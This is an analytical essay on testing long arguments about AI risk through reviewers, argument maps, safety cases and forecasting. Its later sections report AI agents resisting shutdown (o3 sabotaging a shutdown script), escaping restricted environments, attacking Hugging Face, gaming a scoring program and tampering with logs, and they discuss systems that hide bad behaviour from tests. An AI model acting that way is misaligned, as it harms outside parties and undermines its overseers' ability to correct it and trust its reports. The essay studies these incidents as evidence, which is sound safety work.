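A proof assistant can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. Suppose someone defines a safe system as one that never performs an action on a list of forbidden actions, and then leaves the list empty. The program will correctly accept a proof that every system is safe. In pure mathematics, experts can usually spot such problems by reading the definitions. Spotting them is harder when the definitions are meant to describe something outside mathematics, such as a company, a government or an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

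The five-step argument about AI would be easy to formalise in Lean. Someone could take claim (1) as an axiom, add four more axioms in which each claim implies the next, and have Lean confirm that claim (5) follows. The probability that all five claims are true would still be 0.41, because all the doubt would be in the axioms. "Large lead" would be a symbol with no more meaning than before. But a reader who saw "formally verified" might well trust the conclusion more.

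Simulations create the same risk of mistaking precision for accuracy. Running the timelines model a million times would fix the middle of its range of dates to within a few days. But it would not show whether doublings get shorter, an assumption that changes the result by 17 months even in the first row of the table above. Reporting the results under several growth curves helps, because readers can then see the gap between the curves as clearly as the spread within each one.

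Definitions can be tested on familiar cases before anyone relies on them. Turner and colleagues tested their definition of power this way. One of all the possible policies picks the winning lottery ticket, so the definition implies that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. People wouldn't ordinarily say that, because nobody knows which ticket to buy. They therefore proposed a second definition, based on the best policy the agent knows about. Checking the proofs would not have revealed the problem, because the theorems about the first definition were correct.

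## Having other people check the steps

Someone who writes that one developer will gain a "large" lead can change the meaning of "large" two lines later without noticing, because they know what they meant by it. A second reader has only the words on the page, so they are more likely to notice the change. They also know different facts and may want the conclusion to be false. A second reader is useful if they make different mistakes from the author, even if they are no cleverer or more careful.

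Suppose an argument contains one serious mistake, and any one reader has a 50% chance of finding it. If five readers succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 3%. Now suppose half of such mistakes are easy to find, and each reader finds them 90% of the time. The other half come from a false belief all the readers share, and each reader finds them only 10% of the time. Any one reader still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five miss the mistake rises to about 30%.

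Failure to find a flaw in a long argument is limited evidence that the argument is sound, because it can contain an error that its readers cannot locate. Suppose an argument is as likely as not to contain a mistake, and five readers, each with a 50% chance of catching it, find nothing. If the readers are independent, the chance of a mistake falls to 3%. If they tend to miss the same mistakes, so that all five would miss one 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 23%.

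### Why readers miss the same mistakes

If five economists check claim (4), that rivals cannot catch up within a year, and all of them learned about technological races from the same book, all five can miss an error in the book. People who merely think alike can have the same problem. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with nine groups of three students. Groups with similar beliefs were more biased towards the first hypothesis they had reason to favour than groups with mixed beliefs. Nine groups are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect.

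Incentives can also make people agree. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that when group members could see one another's answers, people rewarded for their own accuracy moved towards the group average, which made the answers less diverse and the group less accurate. When the reward depended on the group's performance, diversity and accuracy increased. Moving towards the average often makes sense for someone who wants to be right, but it removes the information that made their answer useful to the others.

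Scoring people by how often they are right can also give them a reason to hide their doubts. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks it 60% likely that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will stay in power for the year. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she expects 0.6 if she predicts with certainty that he will stay, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if she reports 60% and 40%. Five analysts with the same doubts and the same incentive would all predict that he will stay, and their boss would wrongly think that all five were confident.

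Even when a reviewer finds a weakness, the finding may not affect the conclusion. In 2002 US intelligence agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that opened with 42 paragraphs supporting its main judgment. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme appeared in a two-paragraph box at the end of that section. The box was easy to see, but the estimate clearly gave the doubts much less emphasis than the supporting case.

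It therefore makes sense to choose readers with different backgrounds, collect their comments before they see anyone else's, and reward them for finding mistakes. The author should also say which claim each objection would change, and by how much, so that a serious objection isn't just printed in a separate text box.

### Argument maps

An *argument map* is a diagram of which claims support or oppose which others. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) used software that puts each claim in its own box. Boxes under a green bracket labelled "because" form a reason for the claim above them, and boxes under a red bracket labelled "however" form an objection to it. Claims share a bracket if the reason needs all of them, and have separate brackets if each supports the conclusion independently. A dashed border marks an unstated premise that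 the argument needs.

In outline, a map of an argument for claim (4) might look like this:

- Rivals cannot catch up within a year.
  - Because: the leader's AI systems speed up its research several-fold, and rivals have no comparable systems (unstated).
  - Because: the leader has bought most of the available chips.
  - However: rivals could hire the leader's researchers.

The first reason depends on the premise that rivals don't have comparable systems, so a reader who knows they do can reject it without rejecting the second. If the argument had been written as a paragraph of prose, the reader might never have noticed that premise.

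Cullen and colleagues taught mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton University in a 12-week seminar. The students mapped passages from philosophy papers, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and received individual feedback. Before and after the course, they took logical reasoning tests from the US law school admission exam. They improved by 2.6 questions on average, while 56 students who had not taken the seminar improved by 0.5. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a university course. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also marked the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher, though this comparison used only 15 seminar essays and 44 others.

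The university's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, so the researchers mainly recruited the comparison group from students who had wanted a place but not got one. That makes the groups fairly similar in motivation. A bigger problem is that the comparison group did not get equally intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams, so the feedback and the hours of practice might have produced most of the improvement.

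Other evidence on the diagrams themselves is mixed. *Evaluating an intelligent tutoring system for making legal arguments* compared a diagram tool for law students with a text-based alternative. The diagrams helped volunteers in a pilot, especially the weaker students, but made no difference to learning when the course was compulsory. A meta-analysis from May 2026 had more favourable results, particularly for multilingual students, according to FDU, the university where one of its authors works.

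All these results concern how much students learn, not whether a map of a particular argument helps a reviewer find its mistakes. A map probably does help with structural mistakes, such as a missing premise, but it doesn't help with a clearly stated premise that is false.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how well each piece fits each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports each one.

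Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day of training in ACH and then use it, and let the others use any method they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man (such as the language he spoke), and how common each fact was in each tribe.

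| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Of the analysts who used ACH, 36% chose the right answer, Conda, compared with 33% of the others. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm from ACH.

ACH has no step for considering how common each hypothesis is to begin with, and only 3 of the 25 analysts who used it considered the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. Ignoring the sizes led to mistakes because the 12 facts fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda. Someone who ignored them would think the two tribes equally likely, although there are six times as many Conda. Training all the reviewers in one method can therefore lead them all to overlook the same thing.

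ACH improved some habits. Of the 25 analysts who used it, 23 picked out all 12 relevant facts, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 checked how far their answer depended on an assumption, compared with one in the other group. But only one ACH analyst scored the evidence consistently, compared with four of the nine analysts in the other group whose scoring the researchers could assess. Just five ACH analysts followed the instruction to count only contrary evidence. Most of the rest also counted supporting evidence, which was the better method because both kinds bear on the answer.

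### Group reasoning with BARD

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The user enters conditional probabilities for each arrow, and a program calculates what they imply together. The BARD system combines Bayesian networks with the *Delphi method*, in which people answer alone and anonymously, see each other's answers, and then revise their own. The US intelligence agencies' research body paid for BARD's development after the intelligence failure over Iraq and other poor assessments.

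Korb and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to teams that used BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software. The study started with 25 teams and 58 individuals. Both groups received training and solved three problems over five weeks. One problem was like finding a wet lawn, which makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, and then learning that it rained, which should bring the probability of the sprinkler back down. Another was like deciding how much a second medical test adds when it is the same kind as the first and may be wrong for the same reason.

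The teams did much better, with average scores on the three problems 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations above the individuals'. The researchers did not tell the markers which reports came from teams, but markers could sometimes have guessed, because only the BARD reports used the system's template and diagrams. Disguising some reports as the other kind made no detectable difference to the marks. About half the participants dropped out, at similar rates in both groups, and those who stayed may have been better at the task.

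These numbers do not separate the effect of BARD from the effect of working in a team. About five people were active in a typical team, and the team could submit its best individual report. If scores follow a bell curve and a team always recognises its best report, the best of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, even if the software does nothing. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, individuals with the software beat individuals without it by 0.8 standard deviations, so it probably does help. Nobody has compared BARD teams with teams that used ordinary software, but Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with ordinary software would have done as well.

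The problems also suited the tool because they supplied all the probabilities needed to calculate the right answer. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines whatever numbers people enter, true or not. With the AI chain, most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers. BARD could stop a team from counting the same evidence twice, but it could not be used to check whether 0.7 is a good estimate for claim (4).

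### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators developed the idea after a committee in the 1970s found that fixed safety rules quickly went out of date and encouraged people to comply without thinking. Companies now have to make such cases for offshore oil platforms, railways and other dangerous systems, according to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016).

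Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, discuss a case about cyberattacks. A simplified version has three parts:

- Claim: releasing this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
- Argument: the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, and it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.
- Evidence: for example, people who tried conventional attacks with the system's help did no better than people who tried without it.

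A reviewer can question each part separately. "Unacceptable" may have no agreed meaning. An attack that combines old methods in a new way may not clearly belong to either category in the argument. The people in the test may have been less skilled than real attackers or had too little time.

Whoever decides about the release will want to know how much confidence to place in the whole case. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed ways of calculating this. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and the other six used related theories of evidence and belief. Most of the proposals included an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway therefore looked for examples that gave implausible answers, usually by modifying the proposers' examples, and found them for nine of the 12 proposals.

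One proposal calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of the confidence that its specification is correct and the confidence that the proof about it is correct. If the proof is certainly right and the specification is certainly wrong, equal weighting gives a confidence of 0.5. That is too high, because a proof that a program meets the wrong specification is no reason to trust the program.

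A few bad results don't show that a method is worse than an assessor's unaided judgment. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system until experiments or historical studies have shown that they work. That seems right, especially since people who would have questioned a claim made in words can be persuaded by a number with a decimal point.

Barrett and colleagues applied simpler calculations, the product rule and the sum of uncertainties, to a seven-part fragment of the cyber case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part. With 95% confidence in each part, the product would be only 70%. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for parts that depend on predictions, and a complete case has many more than seven parts. The requirement would be less severe if several different arguments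 supported the same claim.

Barrett and colleagues also tried a Delphi process in which language models play all the experts, so that outsiders could reproduce the individual numbers more easily than with a panel of people. However, models trained on much the same text may share many blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of bias towards its own conclusion. The company that wants to sell the system usually writes the safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws. The company would still need to give them enough access and time, and to act on what they find.

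In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A case written before a training run can't include tests of the finished system, so it has to rely on predictions of what the system will be able to do, perhaps based on tests of earlier systems. Barrett and colleagues thought such predictions were the parts of a safety case for which high confidence was hardest to justify.

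### Organised disagreement

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI read the same argument and gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a million. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice tested whether people with such disagreements converge when they explain their reasoning to one another at length.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers, and 89 were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term questions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with rewards for good forecasts and for persuading others. Months of discussion hardly reduced the disagreement about AI. At the end,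 the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute followed this with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read and discussed each other's arguments. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

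| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

If each group had given the other's estimate as much weight as its own, both would have ended at about 12.5%.

The sceptics spent an average of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, so a lack of effort doesn't explain this well. The groups' predictions were fairly similar up to 2030 and differed more after that, so disagreement about the next few years doesn't explain much either. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be about how fast things will happen.

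Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also found that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before believing in a sudden catastrophe. The concerned group started from the observation that more capable species have often driven less capable ones to extinction. Neither assumption is a step in the usual arguments about AI, so people can check every step together and still disagree about the conclusion. Both groups may have been unusually stubborn, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly.

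The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

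## Testing intermediate conclusions against events

Suppose that by 2032 AI systems are doing most AI research, and that progress has sped up several-fold. Claims (1) and (2) are then known to be true, so a reader can replace their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.8, with 1. The probability that all five claims are true rises from 0.41 to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.57. With the earlier fallback of 0.2, the probability of the conclusion rises from 0.53 to 0.65. If people are still doing most of the research when 2032 ends, claim (1) is false and the probability of the conclusion drops to roughly the fallback.

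The figure of 0.57 keeps the old credences for claims (3) to (5), which may need revising even though each already assumed that the earlier claims were true. The reader chose them by imagining a world that they can now observe, and Silver's forecast about Trump shows how badly people can do this. Events also reveal details that the claims left out. If four developers automated their research within two months of one another, a reader might lower their credence in claim (3), that one developer gains a large lead, from 0.9 to 0.4. The product is then 0.25, so the whole story has become less likely even though its first two claims came true. If only one developer has automated its research and the others are far from doing so, claim (3) is almost certain, and the credence in claim (4) should probably be above 0.7.

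### Predictions that can fail

A reader can test part of the argument before 2032 by taking a claim from the middle of the chain and working out what should happen by some earlier date if the claim is true. Before that date, they write down what result would count against the claim, and when the date arrives they score the prediction.

For claim (2), the several-fold speed-up, one prediction might be that by the end of 2028 a randomised trial at a leading AI company will find that research teams finish projects at least twice as fast with AI as without it. Suppose the reader gives this prediction a 0.8 chance of coming true if claim (2) is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. If the prediction comes true, the odds on claim (2) double from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the reader's credence in it from 0.8 to 0.89. If the prediction fails, that credence falls to 0.57. The probability that all five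 claims are true becomes 0.45 after a success and 0.29 after a failure.

A prediction that both sides of a dispute share does not help decide between them. The sceptics and the worried forecasters in the adversarial collaboration mostly agreed about the years up to 2030, so scoring those forecasts will do little to show which group is right about 2100.

The prediction also has to specify what will be measured. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions two results that point in opposite directions. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source software developers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later Anthropic survey of its technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. Someone who had predicted only that "AI will speed up programming" could have cited whichever result suited them.

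Vague predictions are safer for the person making them. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a public record of forecasts, made because the writer thinks AI 2027 is far too dramatic. One forecast is that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027, and readers who disagree about what is scary will disagree about whether it was right. Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to check, and that even a precise one may depend on information that nobody publishes. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes his team's trade-off between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and a detailed scenario, which gives people specific hypotheses to examine even when each one is unlikely.

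The usual way to score a prediction is the *Brier score*:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 90% chance on an event. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

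Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. If the score were just the probability given to the actual outcome, the analyst who thought it 60% likely that Assad would stay in power could raise her expected score by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she expects 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.40 if she claims certainty.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

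In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people for forecasts, some of which could not be fully scored until 2022. He asked whether particular countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
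| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in score for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than non-specialists, and they didn't simply predict proliferation everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists on borders had no advantage. On both topics, forecasts further into the future were less accurate, and error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders.

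Many forecasters also underestimated how risk accumulates over time. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance of an event within five years implies a 41% chance within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Forecasters who gave a probability of at least 10% for the first five years mostly gave probabilities that were too low for longer periods, much as people misjudge the odds over repeated draws from a bag of marbles.

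Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 2% had to round it to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A technology that might transform its own development within a few years is far from slow-moving, so the results give little reason to trust anyone's estimate for claim (5).

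The people who most needed persuading could also explain the results away, because neither camp had said in advance what would change its mind. Those who think long-range forecasting is futile can point to the borders and the easy questions, and those who think it is sometimes possible can point to nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opposing camps agree on questions and commit beforehand to how far each answer would change their views.

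### The record of forecasts about AI

Besides the timelines model that titotal criticised, AI 2027 included detailed predictions for 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, compared those predictions with what had happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
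| A valuation of $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| A leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within categories before averaging across them. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

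The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was low for a different reason. According to the AI Futures Project, it published the scenario before METR's trial came out, and it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. Its updated estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. A forecast can therefore be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the situation at the time of the forecast.

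Lifland and Kokotajlo use the observed pace to adjust their forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed, but the narrow lead is a departure from that path. The narrow lead is also some evidence against claim (3) of the five-step chain, although that claim concerns a world in which research moves much faster than it did in 2025.

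They also graded themselves, and some of the predictions were easy. They admit that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. The first year of a scenario mostly tests its least controversial steps, and they don't expect to know even by the end of 2026 whether the rapid rise will begin in 2027.

Kokotajlo had already drawn attention with his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right, but lists misses such as a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. The blog's author helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. Selection is also a problem, because many people made forecasts in 2021 and readers went looking for the ones that had turned out well. The grading of AI 2027 is more useful in this respect, because people had picked out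 the scenario before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

Forecasters as a group have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that survey respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, when it reached 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some individuals greatly overestimated it. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which it grades as mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 0.6 chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize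 problems in mathematics that year. None did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't settle the larger argument either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. That doubt is about a later step in the argument, which has to be tested separately.

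### Omohundro's prediction

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. He made this prediction long before anyone could test it. His example was a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers took special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This is an early form of the instrumental convergence argument, which Turner and colleagues later tried to make precise.

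Nobody can give the prediction a Brier score, because it has no date or probability. Two qualifications also make it hard to refute. Omohundro applied it to "sufficiently advanced" systems, and on his website he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If a chess program lets people switch it off, a defender of the prediction can therefore say that the program is too simple to count or that its designers counteracted the drive. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds exceptions, such as a system that destroys itself so that a more capable one with the same goal can take over. The title of Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical post on an academic blog, summed up a common reaction.

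Behaviour of roughly this kind has since appeared. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. It still did so, but much less often, when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The Decoder describes a report of 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from restricted environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done (*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

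The largest incident came in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills shared an unauthorised message board. Many of them used it to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

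Someone who accepts Omohundro's argument can fairly say this confirms it. The agents had a narrow goal, to do well on a test, and they broke into an outside company's computers to pursue it, much as the chess robot would. The match is incomplete because the agents concentrated on the scoring program, not on survival or on gathering resources for general use.

The incident may instead have resulted from how the agents were trained and tested. Developers train such systems by rewarding them for passing tests, so if cheating sometimes earns the reward, the systems can learn to cheat. The test was also about hacking, so attacking computers was close to what the agents had been asked to do. A system trained differently and given a different kind of task might not do anything similar.

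The evidence so far barely favors either explanation, because both make the incident fairly likely. Suppose a reader thinks a general tendency and a habit learned from particular training are equally probable, and gives the incident a 0.6 chance under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second. The probability they assign to the general tendency then rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. The incident is much stronger evidence against the view that capable agents do what their users intend.

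A better test would be to change the training. If the behaviour is a habit, it should mostly disappear in systems whose developers have removed the rewards for cheating. If it is a general tendency, it should reappear wherever breaking the rules helps with a long task. METR has called for investigations to try to trace misbehaviour to particular parts of training. The July investigation couldn't do this because three people had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

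The two explanations also overlap. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). One commenter suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This is still close to what Omohundro meant by a drive, which doesn't require a wish to survive for its own sake. Training may explain the system's goal and much of its persistence, and the usefulness of breaking rules may explain the rest of its behavior.

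### Thought experiments beside extrapolation

In 2008, when existing systems offered almost nothing to observe, Omohundro reasoned from what an ideal goal-seeking system would do. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, argues that such reasoning still deserves weight when there are systems to study. As machine-learning systems get larger, they often gain abilities that nobody designed, so extending current trends will miss some of what comes next. He therefore recommends reasoning from several reference classes, which he calls *anchors*. One is current systems. Another is humans, since future systems will presumably learn to plan over months and use tools as people do. A third comes from asking what a perfect optimiser would do.

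The perfect optimiser is useful because it suggests predictions that the other anchors don't. Steinhardt says it led to the prediction that language models would repeat popular falsehoods, since training rewards them for producing likely text, not for telling the truth. He also imagines an AI agent that does most of its learning while working on long tasks instead of during training. Its behaviour would then depend less on its developers' training and more on whatever drives it already had. Researchers could test this by checking whether an agent behaves differently late in a long task.

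*Anchor Weights for ML* uses a version of cluster thinking. It gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. Thought experiments get about 19% of the total weight across all nine anchors.

He thinks thought experiments are poor at predicting details. Early ones imagined a single AI system far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. The July incident fits this pattern fairly well, since it involved more than a thousand agents sharing a message board, where Omohundro had imagined one robot.

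Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, questions whether toy examples built on vague ideas such as "goals" and "optimisation power" are strong evidence, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Developers have trained systems to do many tasks that nobody can specify precisely, which counts against the many toy examples suggesting that machines will struggle to follow human preferences because those preferences are so hard to specify.

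Thought experiments seem to deserve modest weight. Some have succeeded, but people remember the successes better than the failures, and nobody kept a list in advance. They are most useful for suggesting what to test.

### Conclusions that nobody can wait for

Testing against events works badly when the event is a catastrophe. If claim (5) describes an outcome that people want to prevent, the outcome would be excellent evidence for the claim but would come too late to help them prevent it, and if the outcome were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

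Scores calculated before a catastrophe can also mislead. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave a lower chance of nuclear war within 25 years than the other forecasters, 11% against 18%, so they scored better. They would have scored worse if a war had broken out in the first ten years. The Brier score also penalizes extreme confidence too lightly in such cases. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it one chance in 1,000 scores 0.998, only slightly worse than the 0.980 for someone who gave it one in 100. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which gives 6.9 and 4.6 for the same forecasts.

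Tests on weaker systems offer a partial substitute. Cold Takes' *Appendices* compares researchers who rely on them to aliens trying to learn whether approaching humans will conquer their planet, with only mice to experiment on. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky gives four reasons to doubt such tests. A system might hide its bad behaviour, or behave well only while people are in control. Today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, and systems far beyond human ability may act in ways that no earlier test could reveal.

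The mouse comparison has weakened. The writer made it because models lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation to behave well just to pass a test. Agents that spend days trying to deceive a scoring program are closer to being able to do that.

Even so, a bad result on a weaker system is more informative than a good one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a future system would seize power if it could. Tests on an earlier version have a 30% chance of producing an alarming result if the future system would seize power, and a 5% chance if it wouldn't. An alarming result would raise the reader's estimate to 86%, while a clean result would lower it only to 42%, so a developer's report that all the tests went well is weaker evidence than it may seem.

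Partial tests can also trigger precautions before the final step. A government worried about claim (5) could decide now what to require, such as outside inspection of the largest training runs, if a trial finds that AI has halved the time research takes. If it starts that discussion only after claim (2) has come true, AI progress will already be several times faster, while laws will probably take as long to pass as they do now.
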